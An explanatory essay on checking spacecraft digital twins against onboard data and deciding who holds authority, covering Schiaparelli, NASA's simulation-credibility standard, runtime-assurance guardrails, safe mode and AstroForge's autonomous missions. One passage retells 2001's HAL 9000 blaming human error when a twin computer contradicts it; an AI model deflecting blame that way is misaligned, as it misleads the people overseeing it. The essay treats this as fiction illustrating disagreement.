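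Suppose engineers initially think an altimeter failure is ten times as likely as a large error in the prediction. The altimeter reading then rises by 3 kilometres. A terrain map shows a 3-kilometre cliff near the lander's path, and the timing fits. If the prediction had left out the cliff, a reading like this would be quite likely, perhaps 50%. A broken altimeter could produce almost any reading at any moment, so the chance of this one is perhaps 1%. The odds become

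10 × 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.2

The chance that the sensor has failed falls from 91% to 17%. Without the map, a sudden 3-kilometre drop in the ground might also seem to have only a 1% chance, so the odds of failure would stay at ten to one and rejecting the altimeter would look reasonable.

A second altimeter would help even more. Suppose it uses a different method and shows the same rise. If the first altimeter is broken, there might be a 0.1% chance that the second would agree with it by accident. If the first is working, the chance that they agree is about 99%. The odds that the first altimeter is broken therefore drop to 0.0002, or about 1 in 5,000.

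This assumes the two altimeters fail independently. If they are identical, and the fault in the first has a 10% chance of producing the same reading in the second, the odds are only about 1 in 50. A cheap sensor of a different type may therefore be more useful than an exact spare.

Schiaparelli already had evidence of this kind, because it was receiving radar echoes from the ground, which would have been practically impossible if it had been upside down. The inquiry suggests that the lander could have used the radar to work out its tilt about two axes, and that it might then have landed safely. But its software had no way to allow for an error in its tilt estimate. In terms of Bayes' rule, the designers had given such an error a prior probability of zero, which no evidence could raise.

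After the crash, the investigators had to choose between *S* and *M* themselves. The telemetry showed much faster rotation than the simulations had predicted, so either the rotation sensor had malfunctioned or the parachute model was wrong. They used the lander's accelerometers as a third source, since these were mounted away from the centre of gravity and rotation affected their readings too. The rotation calculated from them matched the sensor's measurements well. NASA and JPL also ran a more detailed parachute model, and in many of its simulated openings the lander rotated too fast for the sensor. The investigation therefore showed that the sensor had been working and the original simulation was wrong.

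This is a useful precedent for digital twins on the ground. Hill lists monitoring the integrity of sensors and telemetry as one use of an operational twin. A twin can do this well for a component that engineers understand thoroughly, such as a heater with years of flight data. In new terrain or a new phase of flight, the error is more likely to be in the twin. If operators treat every disagreement as a sensor problem, they will reject correct data, as the ispace filter did.

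### When agreement proves little

Even when the twin and the spacecraft agree, both can be wrong if the same mistake affects them. Engineers call this a common-cause error. It might occur because the twin runs the onboard software's code, uses its map, or relies on assumptions that the same team made for both.

The first of three examples from Schiaparelli's development was a wrong sign in the model of the navigation algorithm. The company writing the flight software received this model and copied the mistake, so a comparison between the model and the software would have shown perfect agreement. Tests after the flight showed that the sign error had not contributed to the crash.

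The second was the parachute. The team had an end-to-end simulator for the whole landing and a test bench with real electronics. Neither modelled the parachute's sideways movement or the changes in its area as it opened. The inquiry found that the changes in area alone could explain the fast rotation. Because the simulator and the test bench both left out these effects, their agreement was no evidence that the lander would rotate slowly enough.

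The third was the saturation flag. The lander's main contractor, rather than the sensor's supplier, had written the mathematical model of the sensor. Nobody measured the flag's duration when the sensor was delivered, or tested the sensor's behaviour at saturation afterwards. The test bench couldn't have exposed the mistake, because engineers had no way to feed simulated motion into the real sensor there. The inquiry recommends that suppliers build such models, or at least formally validate them.

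A small calculation shows how much a shared error can cost. Suppose 10% of a rover's route choices are wrong. A fully independent twin approves every good choice and catches 90% of the bad ones. The chance that an approved route is wrong is

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 1.1%

Now suppose half of the bad choices come from a map that the rover and the twin share. The twin approves all of those and still catches 90% of the rest, so it approves 55% of bad choices overall:

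(0.1 × 0.55) / (0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9) = 5.8%

Improving the twin's physics would barely help, because the chance would drop only to 5.3% even if the twin caught every error that didn't come from the map. Checking the map against a new image could lower it much more.

Combining several simulators has the same limitation. If two predictions each have a standard deviation of 30 metres and their errors are independent, their average has a standard deviation of 21 metres. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the figure is 29 metres. An engineer who wrongly assumed independence would underestimate *P* and give the sensors too little weight.

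A close copy of the onboard software is still useful for finding differences between the two, such as the Remote Agent's mismatched asteroid file, but not for finding mistakes they share.

In a handbook on models and simulations, NASA (2026) distinguishes two risks in validation. "Model builder's risk" is the risk of rejecting a valid model, for example because the measurements used to test it were bad. "Model user's risk" is the risk of accepting an invalid one. NASA considers the second potentially more dangerous because a bad model can match bad data very well, which leaves nobody a reason to keep looking for errors.

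To reduce both risks, the handbook recommends that modellers and experimenters understand each other's methods thoroughly, but that those checking the model and those checking the measurements don't share results before the comparison. This is sensible, because people who have seen the measurements can adjust the model to match them. This separation is harder to arrange for a digital twin in operation, because engineers update it with flight data to make it match the spacecraft. They could hold back some of the telemetry and test the twin on that.

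The handbook also covers surrogate models, which are fast approximations of slower simulations. A surrogate shares all the assumptions of the simulation it approximates and has its own limitations. If engineers train a neural network on runs from a simulator with no cliffs, the network's agreement with that simulator is not evidence about cliffs.

### Scoring a simulation

Engineers can use NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009B, to describe how well supported a simulation is. The current revision (NASA, 2024) separates the quality of the model from the quality of a particular result. Five factors cover how the team built the model: the origin of its data, verification, validation, technical review, and management of the work. Six more cover how the model is used, including whether it suits the question, how well the team understands the uncertainty, and how much small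 changes in the inputs affect the answer.

Each factor gets a score from 0 to 4. The scores for validation illustrate the scale:

| Score | Evidence for the model |
|---|---|
| 4 | It matches the real system in its real operating environment, over the full range of operation |
| 3 | It matches the real system in a representative environment |
| 2 | It matches a sufficiently similar system |
| 1 | Its concept suits the problem and compares well with available information |
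| 0 | Insufficient evidence |

A team can also reach the upper levels by matching a more detailed simulation that has already reached them. This saves work, but it can pass on that simulation's mistakes.

The standard advises against combining the scores. This is a good rule because an average could hide the one weakness that matters. A landing simulator with excellent documentation but poor validation might average 3 out of 4.

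According to NASA's handbook, the validation score for a one-of-a-kind spacecraft can be at most 3 before its first flight, because only the real mission can supply data from the real environment. Even a 3 depends on what counts as representative. Schiaparelli's team cancelled a high-altitude parachute drop test, but the inquiry into the crash found that the test wouldn't have revealed the problem. The test would have been subsonic, whereas the parachute on Mars opened at about twice the speed of sound.

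NASA also has a scale for how strongly a simulation influences a decision. It runs from "negligible", where the decision rests mainly on observations of the real system, to "controlling", where the simulation is the only information available. This rating and the consequences of a wrong decision together determine which simulations clearly need to follow the whole standard. These include any controlling simulation where an error could cause even moderate harm.

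The influence scale somewhat resembles a Kalman filter, in that the simulation matters less as better measurements arrive. But the Kalman gain is calculated from how accurate the prediction is, while the influence scale records only how much people rely on it, and they can rely heavily on a simulation that hasn't been well validated. The end-to-end simulator was the Schiaparelli team's only tool for checking the whole landing in advance, so its influence was very high before it could have earned the top validation score.

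The standard's most practical rule concerns the domain of validation, the range of conditions in which the model has matched real data. Engineers who use a model outside this range must attach a warning to the results, stating which limit they exceeded, by how much, and what the consequences might be. NASA's rules did not govern ispace's lander, but a similar warning when the landing site changed could have prompted someone to compare the new route with the terrain in the simulations.

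### What the scores leave open

NASA does not set a minimum score. Each project chooses its own thresholds with an independent technical authority, and the decision-makers judge whether the simulation is credible enough. A report must include either an estimate of the uncertainty or a clear statement that no estimate is available. According to the handbook, following the standard is separate from scoring well. A project could therefore comply fully with a simulation that scores zero, as long as it reports that score.

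A fixed minimum would be hard to defend, since the standard covers everything from telescope optics to parachutes. But the approach depends on managers willing to act on a low score. According to the Schiaparelli inquiry, pre-flight Monte Carlo simulations had already shown that rotation faster than 150 degrees per second was possible, but the team didn't examine what the lander would do in such a worst case. A better documentation score would not have changed that.

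Projects must also judge what counts as a match. At a minimum, the standard requires the uncertainty ranges of the model and the measurements to overlap. Suppose a model predicts a temperature of 50 degrees, give or take 40, and the sensor reads 80, give or take 5. The ranges overlap, but the prediction is too vague to be useful. If a more precise model predicts 70, give or take 4, its range doesn't overlap with the sensor's, although its prediction is much closer. Projects therefore need their own limits on how wide a prediction's range can be.

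Some of the factors are harder to score for AI models. NASA advises engineers to test these models on data kept separate from the training data, to include abnormal conditions, and to check whether the training data are "too clean" for the model to cope with noisy readings. But even the developers of "open" models often release only the weights, so outside engineers can't inspect the training data and may be unable to tell whether a validation example is new to the model.

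Digital twins pose a further problem because the model keeps changing. Under NASA's standard, a model is assessed at release and its results are assessed at each use. If engineers recalibrate a twin every day, last month's validation score may no longer apply. The National Academies' *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024) therefore calls for verification, validation and uncertainty measurement throughout a twin's life.

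This is more a research agenda than a scoring system, and it identifies two gaps that matter especially for spacecraft. The first is how to validate a twin in conditions it hasn't encountered, such as a landing on new terrain. The second is how far a twin can check itself automatically while running. Innovation tests partly address the second gap, since they can show within seconds that the twin no longer fits the data. They don't help with the first because they need readings from the new conditions, which aren't available until the spacecraft is already there.

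The National Academies also conclude that a twin should be fit for its purpose, so engineers must decide how much fidelity a given decision needs. An altitude error of 50 metres hardly matters when a lander opens its parachute at 12 kilometres, but it could cause a crash when the lander shuts down its engines. Willcox and Segundo, in *The role of computational science in digital twins*, summarise the research agenda and warn that digital twins currently get more publicity than the evidence of their success justifies. Willcox is hardly hostile to the idea, as she also worked on the twins that Henao-Garcia and colleagues designed for spacecraft approaching each other in orbit.

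## Who should decide when the twin and the onboard system disagree?

In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the ship's computer, HAL 9000, predicts that a unit controlling the main antenna will fail within 72 hours. An astronaut replaces the unit, but the crew finds nothing wrong with the old one. Mission Control then reports that a matching 9000 computer on Earth has found HAL's prediction to be a mistake. HAL blames human error and proposes putting the old unit back to see whether it fails.

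The two computers share a design, and Mission Control evidently has data about the unit, but the film never establishes that the computers share an internal state. A recorded briefing later reveals that HAL alone had known the mission's real purpose during the flight, and viewers don't learn whether the computer on Earth also knew it. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel, two computers on Earth agree that HAL is wrong, and Mission Control suspects a conflict in HAL's programming. If those two ran the same program on the same data, though, the second computer's agreement added almost no evidence that HAL was wrong.

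A disagreement like this doesn't show which system is right. HAL's crew could test the unit, but an uncrewed spacecraft has nobody on board to do that, so engineers have to settle in advance who will make the final decision.

Who decides can vary from one function to another. European space standards define four levels of autonomy. At the lowest, controllers on Earth command the spacecraft directly and store timed commands on board only for emergencies. At the second, the spacecraft follows a timetable written on Earth. At the third, it reacts to events by itself, and at the highest, it receives goals and makes its own plans. A spacecraft could work at the highest level when choosing what to photograph and at the second when firing its engine.

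### Approval from the ground

People on Earth have more computing power than the spacecraft, and often more time. They may also have information that it lacks, such as images from orbit, and they decide what the mission is for. These are good reasons to make a spacecraft wait for approval before it does anything unusual. Deep Space 1's managers used this authority when they refused to fly the patch for the Remote Agent.

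ESA was similarly cautious with Hera, its mission to the asteroid Didymos and its moon Dimorphos. GMV, which leads the consortium behind Hera's guidance system, says the original plan was to turn on the fully autonomous mode only towards the end of the mission.

The obvious objection is that approval from Earth takes too long. If a spacecraft detected a plume while mapping Neptune's moon Triton during a flyby, it would have to wait about eight hours for a reply, and by then it could be far away.

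A partial answer from JPL's work on autonomous operations is to approve goals instead of actions. In the workflow that Castano and colleagues propose, scientists can request more observations than the spacecraft has room for, as long as they rank them. A quick simulation of the most likely course of events shows whether the goals are feasible. More detailed simulations then produce a range of possible outcomes, and the team looks closely at any that come near a limit. The team adjusts the goals and repeats the process until everyone agrees, then sends the goals to the spacecraft.

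For the Triton flyby, the team could agree beforehand that a plume is more important than the map. The onboard software would then observe the plume and rearrange the mapping to lose as little coverage as possible. This keeps people in charge of priorities without making the spacecraft wait, but it works only for events the team has anticipated.

Strict approval also makes it hard for new software to earn trust, because ground controllers who can always refuse its decisions will often have a sensible reason to. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* describes a "trust gap", in which engineers don't trust autonomous systems enough to test them extensively, so the systems don't get the testing they need to earn that trust.

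ESA got around this by running tests on the way to the asteroid, when mistakes mattered less. A few days after launch, Hera's pointing and navigation system targeted Earth, and during a later flyby, its navigation algorithms targeted Mars. GMV reports that these tests made ESA confident enough to allow autonomous navigation from the start of operations at Didymos, several months early.

That seems a reasonable decision, although GMV is describing the success of its own product. The tests were evidence that the system worked, but weaker evidence that it would work at Didymos, because an asteroid 730 metres across with a 151-metre moon is a very different target from a planet.

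### Authority on board

The argument for letting the spacecraft decide is that it has fresher data than the ground and can act without waiting for a reply. In late November 2026, Hera was 193.5 million kilometres from Earth, so a signal took nearly 11 minutes to arrive, and the spacecraft would have waited at least 21.5 minutes for a reply. A spacecraft drifting towards an asteroid at 10 centimetres per second would move about 130 metres in that time, most of the width of Dimorphos. ESA's *Deep space first* reports that Hera has since fired its thrusters to change course with no supervision from the ground, a first for a European deep space mission.

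Hera's pictures also show how quickly a ground model can become outdated. They revealed hundreds of previously unknown boulders around the two asteroids and showed that Dimorphos is tumbling chaotically. A twin built before arrival would not have contained those boulders. But engineers can add them once the pictures reach Earth, so the spacecraft's advantage over the twin is temporary, and it exists only if the onboard software can recognise a boulder and respond appropriately.

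Some direct evidence suggests that onboard estimates can be better than those made on the ground. CAPSTONE, a small NASA satellite near the Moon, went through periods without navigation data from Earth. Its software photographed the Moon, Earth and other bodies with a star tracker camera and calculated the satellite's position from the images. NASA reports that this "at times outperformed ground-based methods" for real-time navigation. Because the comparison covers only the satellite's position at that moment, it doesn't show that the software would have been better at planning the next month's orbit, which depends less on the latest measurement.

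Fresh data don't help if the software misreads them, as the crashes of Hakuto-R and Schiaparelli showed. But ground approval could not have saved Schiaparelli, which needed a better check on board because it hit the surface before news of its faulty estimate could reach Earth.

### Freedom within limits

A third option is to let the onboard software choose freely within set limits. A separate mechanism, called runtime assurance, blocks, alters or replaces any command that would break a limit. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* presents it as a way to close the trust gap. If runtime assurance changes a dangerous command instead of ending the test, engineers can learn how new software behaves close to its limits, where the most useful data are.

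The CubeSat in that paper had to keep its sensor at least 45 degrees from the Sun. Call the angle between them *θ*. The simplest guardrail has an explicit monitor, which checks a mathematical condition:

*θ* ≥ 45°

This is easy to compute and test, but a turning satellite can't stop immediately. Suppose the sensor is 60 degrees from the Sun and turning towards it at 2 degrees per second, and the reaction wheels can slow the turn by 0.1 degrees per second every second. Stopping takes 20 seconds, during which the satellite turns another 20 degrees. The sensor ends up 40 degrees from the Sun, even though the satellite passed the monitor's check.

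A better condition includes the stopping distance. If *ω* is the speed of the turn towards the Sun and *α* is the rate at which the wheels can slow it,

*θ* − *ω*² / (2*α*) ≥ 45°

With these numbers, the satellite has to start braking at 65 degrees.

Often there is no simple formula like this, for example because fuel is moving in the tanks or several wheels are near their maximum speed. A predictive monitor, which the paper calls "implicit", instead simulates the next part of the flight and checks whether the spacecraft stays within its limits. The simulation should include the backup manoeuvre, to check whether the spacecraft could still get away safely if it obeyed the next command and then switched to the backup. The monitor is in effect a small onboard simulator, with the same kinds of error as the simulators on the ground.

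Once a monitor predicts a violation, the guardrail can respond by switching or filtering. A switching guardrail transfers control from the onboard software to a backup. The backup may only deal with the danger, by turning the sensor away from the Sun, or it may be a simpler controller that can complete the task. Astrobee's software did something similar during the failed docking. Switching is easy to understand, but it can be more cautious than necessary, and each switch usually handles only one or a few limits.

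A filtering guardrail changes the command as little as possible. Let *u* be the rate at which *θ* changes, so that a negative *u* brings the sensor closer to the Sun. If the network asks for *u*ₙ, the filter chooses the *u* that minimises

(*u* − *u*ₙ)² subject to *u* ≥ −*γ*(*θ* − 45°)

Here *γ* sets how quickly the sensor may approach the limit. Engineers call *θ* − 45° a control barrier function because the condition stops it from falling below zero.

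Suppose *γ* is 0.1 per second and the network commands a turn towards the Sun at 2 degrees per second. At 80 degrees, the filter would allow up to 3.5 degrees per second, so it leaves the command alone. At 60 degrees, it reduces the speed to 1.5 degrees per second, and at 50 degrees, to 0.5. At 45 degrees, it allows no further approach. If the satellite's orbit is carrying the sensor towards the Sun, the filter has to turn the satellite away to keep *u* from becoming negative. This simple version assumes the wheels can change speed instantly, so a real filter would also have to account for stopping distance.

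A filter can apply several limits at once by adding a condition for each. Sometimes no command satisfies them all, as when the Sun moves too close to the direction the sensor should face. So engineers have to decide in advance which limits are hard, meaning the spacecraft must never break them, and which are soft. For the CubeSat, avoiding the Sun took priority over pointing at the target.

The guardrail also needs access to the right commands. The CubeSat's network chose only which directions to turn to. A guardrail at that level can reject or change a target direction, but it also has to check the path or add a detour, because two directions on opposite sides of the Sun can each be 60 degrees from it while the shortest turn between them crosses the Sun.

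Flight evidence for guardrails on learned controllers is still limited. In the CubeSat's flight, the network kept the sensor outside the 45-degree zone by itself, so the flight did not show whether a guardrail would have caught a mistake. The paper leaves its analysis of guardrail performance to future work. Advanced Space (2024), the company running the CAPSTONE experiment, reports that a neural network designed a manoeuvre and an onboard "Safety Check" then validated it. This is encouraging, but the check has not yet had to stop a bad manoeuvre.

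### When the guardrail is wrong

A guardrail depends on accurate measurements. If the satellite's estimate of *θ* is 5 degrees too high, the guardrail will allow the sensor to within 40 degrees of the Sun while calculating the angle as 45. Engineers can add a margin for this error. If the error has a standard deviation of 2 degrees, a margin of three standard deviations would raise the limit from 45 to 51 degrees and leave less time for observing.

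No reasonable margin would cover an error like Schiaparelli's 165 degrees. With an attitude estimate that wrong, a guardrail meant to protect the sensor could point it directly at the Sun. A separate source of data would help more. If the network gets its attitude from a star tracker, the guardrail could use a Sun sensor, which measures the direction of the Sun relative to the satellite. The guardrail could then calculate *θ* without the attitude estimate.

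The limit can be wrong, too. If someone enters 35 degrees instead of 45, the guardrail will enforce 35. A limit can also be too strict, like the one that made Hakuto-R's software reject a correct altitude. Engineers therefore need to test whether a guardrail intervenes when it shouldn't, as well as whether it intervenes when it should.

A rover can take a needless detour without coming near a limit, so even a perfect guardrail doesn't show whether a decision is good. This is a gap in the third position and one reason to have people review decisions afterwards.

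### Safe mode

The most familiar backup is safe mode, in which the spacecraft stops its work, faces the Sun and waits for instructions. This returns authority to the ground, so it is a good response to a disagreement the onboard software can't resolve. But it stops the mission, and it works only if the spacecraft can survive the wait.

Safe mode has to respect the same limits as everything else. If a satellite's sensor points 30 degrees from the direction its solar panels face, turning the panels straight at the Sun would break the 45-degree limit. A guardrail that fell back on this safe mode would cause the violation it was supposed to prevent.

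It can also depend on the part that has failed. Pointing at the Sun, for example, does little good if the solar panels can't collect enough light. AstroForge, a Californian company that wants to mine asteroids, launched a probe called Odin in February 2025 and couldn't establish sustained contact with it. Space.com's *Hope is all but lost for private asteroid probe in deep space* quotes the company's leading theory at the time, that Odin had started in a Sun-pointing safe mode but had trouble deploying its solar panels. The company later concluded that the panels had failed to deploy properly, leaving the probe short of power, according to ISS Tracker's *AstroForge completes DeepSpace-2 spacecraft*.

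AstroForge designed its next spacecraft, DeepSpace-2, to get some power even with its solar panels folded. *Flight Software at AstroForge*, by chief executive Matt Gialich, describes two protective modes. When power is very low, the spacecraft turns off everything except communication, power management and temperature control. Once it has enough power, it enters safe mode and uses its wheels to face the Sun.

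Two radiation-hardened microcontrollers manage power and can restart the main computers or shut off the propulsion system. This is a sensible arrangement for any guardrail, because a crash in the main software won't necessarily disable the guardrail too.

In safe mode, DeepSpace-2 sends a health message of only 12 bytes, covering its power switches, heaters and radio. This shows that the spacecraft is still operating, but it is far too little data to update a detailed twin. Engineers on the ground may therefore regain authority when they know least about the spacecraft.

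### Five questions for dividing authority

Each of the three positions suits some decisions better than others. The following procedure is a synthesis of the arguments for them, not a standard that any agency has adopted. It uses five questions:

1. Is there time to ask Earth?
2. Can the spacecraft safely wait, or undo the action later?
3. Does the spacecraft have data that the twin lacks?
4. Has the twin matched real data under these conditions?
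5. How independent is the twin from the onboard software?

Engineers compare how long the spacecraft has before it must act with how long a reply from the ground would take, including the analysis and any wait for an antenna. If there is too little time, the onboard software has to decide within its limits, and the ground can influence the decision only through rules it sent up beforehand.

If there is time, the spacecraft should usually wait when a mistake would be hard to undo, and continue when it would be easy to correct. Suppose the action has a probability *p* of causing a loss *L*, a ground review would catch the problem with probability *q*, and waiting costs *W*. Waiting is worthwhile if

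*p* × *q* × *L* > *W*

If losing a rover would mean losing 1,000 sols of work, and a review that takes one sol would catch half of the mistakes that could destroy it, the rover should wait for review whenever the chance of losing it is above 0.2%.

Some irreversible decisions don't look dangerous because they don't put the spacecraft at risk. In one of Castano and colleagues' scenarios, the spacecraft watches for a rare event in Neptune's magnetic field and discards the detailed data if it finds none. Nobody on Earth can then check whether the software missed something. Keeping a small random sample of the rejected data would make that decision partly reversible.

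The last three questions determine how much weight to give the twin's disagreement. If the spacecraft has newer data, engineers should get those data and rerun the twin before overruling either system. If nobody has tested the twin in these conditions, the disagreement is a reason to investigate, but a poor reason to assume that the spacecraft is wrong. If the twin runs the same code as the spacecraft, the disagreement probably comes from different inputs or a different internal state, so engineers should check those first.

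The spacecraft can notice a disagreement before it acts only if it has the twin's forecast on board. Engineers could send the forecast with the plan, for instance as the range of battery charge they expect at the start of a drive.

### A delayed drive and a landing abort

Suppose that, according to the twin, a Mars rover should start a drive at 13:00 with its battery 60% to 70% charged. The morning is unusually cold, so the wheel motors need more heating. At 14:00, the onboard planner proposes starting at 14:30 with a charge of 55%, which is outside the range of the ground simulations. The drive must start by 15:00.

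With Mars at its farthest from Earth and half an hour spent on analysis, a reply would arrive at 15:14 at the earliest. Ground controllers can't approve the drive in time, but the rover could safely stay where it is and lose a sol.

The rover measured its charge, while the twin only predicted it. The twin has a good record with the rover's battery and runs the same planner code, so the difference probably comes from the twin's inputs. The cold morning explains the difference well. If the drive uses 10% of the battery, the rover will finish with 45%, above the 40% minimum. It should go ahead, but stop if the charge gets too close to the minimum.

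Suppose instead that the twin and the rover disagree about the ground. The rover's cameras show a firm surface, but the twin uses an orbital map that shows sand there, and it predicted heavy wheel slip. The map is a separate source of information that the rover's navigation software doesn't have. A sand trap could end the mission, and the cameras can't measure how firm the ground is below the surface. The rover should wait, even though the delay and the loss of a sol are the same as before.

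A landing allows much less time to wait. Suppose a lander is descending to the Moon and has 30 seconds left in which it can still start climbing back to orbit. Its altimeter suddenly shows it 3 kilometres higher than the twin forecast. A signal takes only 2.6 seconds to reach Earth and return, but if engineers need a minute to agree on an answer, it will arrive too late.

Continuing with the wrong altitude is a worse mistake than aborting unnecessarily, because it could destroy the spacecraft. An unnecessary abort wastes fuel and perhaps the only chance to land, but it keeps the spacecraft intact. The lander has fresh measurements, and nobody has tested the twin over this terrain. If the lander's navigation estimate relies on the same terrain map as the twin, their agreement should count as only one piece of evidence.

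The engineers could therefore load a rule like this before the descent:

- If a second altimeter of a different type confirms the reading, accept it over the forecast, and continue if there is enough fuel to land from the new altitude.
- If the altimeters disagree and an abort is still possible, abort.
- If an abort is no longer possible, continue with the estimate that best fits all the sensors, and reject any value that is physically impossible.

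People on Earth make the difficult choice of how much risk to accept for a landing, and the lander applies that choice to measurements they haven't seen. Many landers can't climb back into orbit. For those landers, only the first and third parts of the rule are useful, and they have to weigh their sensors against the forecast correctly the first time.

### A mission without commands

AstroForge plans to go further than any of these examples. It intends to launch a spacecraft called Autonomy-1 in early 2027 and have it complete its entire mission after separating from the rocket "without a single command from the ground" (Wall, 2026, *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*). The spacecraft will send telemetry and scientific data to Earth, so engineers can follow its decisions, but they don't plan to send anything back.

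Autonomy-1 will stay near Earth, according to Futuro's Ukrainian translation of the article, so the usual argument for onboard autonomy, communication delay, doesn't apply. AstroForge's reason is mainly cost, because it wants to mine asteroids with many spacecraft and controlling each one by hand would be difficult and expensive. A new onboard system called Solo will make the decisions, running on top of AstroForge's existing flight software, which is deterministic and based on physical models. That software could in principle enforce limits on Solo, but the article doesn't describe which prevails in a conflict.

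Solo is due to have its first test in space on DeepSpace-2, which as of September 2026 AstroForge planned to launch towards a near-Earth asteroid later that year. Solo will run in "shadow mode", receiving the spacecraft's data and making decisions that the spacecraft doesn't carry out. This cautious first step gives Solo real sensor data, including faults and gaps.

Shadow mode has the same weakness as a test on recorded data, because the spacecraft doesn't respond to Solo's commands. If Solo would turn to the Sun to recharge but the flight software keeps photographing the asteroid, engineers can't see how Solo's choice would have turned out. A simulator that carries out Solo's commands could show them. DeepSpace-2's flight will also be a limited guide to conditions near Earth, where a satellite may pass in and out of Earth's shadow many times a day.

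The testing AstroForge has described in detail is of DeepSpace-2 itself. AstroForge's engineers run several simulated tests on every change to the flight software. They have only one set-up with real flight hardware, so they run automated tests there a couple of times a day. They test some dangerous faults, such as a battery failure, only in simulation.

Gialich (2025), in *Spacecraft Test and Integration*, describes more realistic hardware tests than Odin had. The company had tested Odin's solar panels by carrying the spacecraft outside around noon for more than two weeks, and got at most five minutes of continuous power. For DeepSpace-2, it bought four lamps that match the strength of sunlight in Earth orbit. It also tests the electronics in a vacuum at extreme temperatures, and plans to fire the thruster in a large vacuum chamber.

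These tests make it more likely that Solo's spacecraft will work, but neither of Gialich's accounts covers tests of Solo's decisions. AstroForge's record also suggests that hardware may be the harder problem. Its first satellite, in 2023, couldn't start its refining demonstration, and its second was Odin. NASA's *Integrating Model-Based Systems Engineering and Fault Management to Enable Autonomous Space Missions* (2026) treats the ability to detect and compensate for faults without people as a requirement for fully autonomous operations. A flight without faults would show that Solo can handle routine work but reveal little about this ability.

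Engineers will be watching Autonomy-1 with almost no signal delay. If something goes wrong, they may have to choose between rescuing the spacecraft and completing the demonstration. AstroForge's announcement, as reported in Wall's article, gives no conditions for when they would step in.
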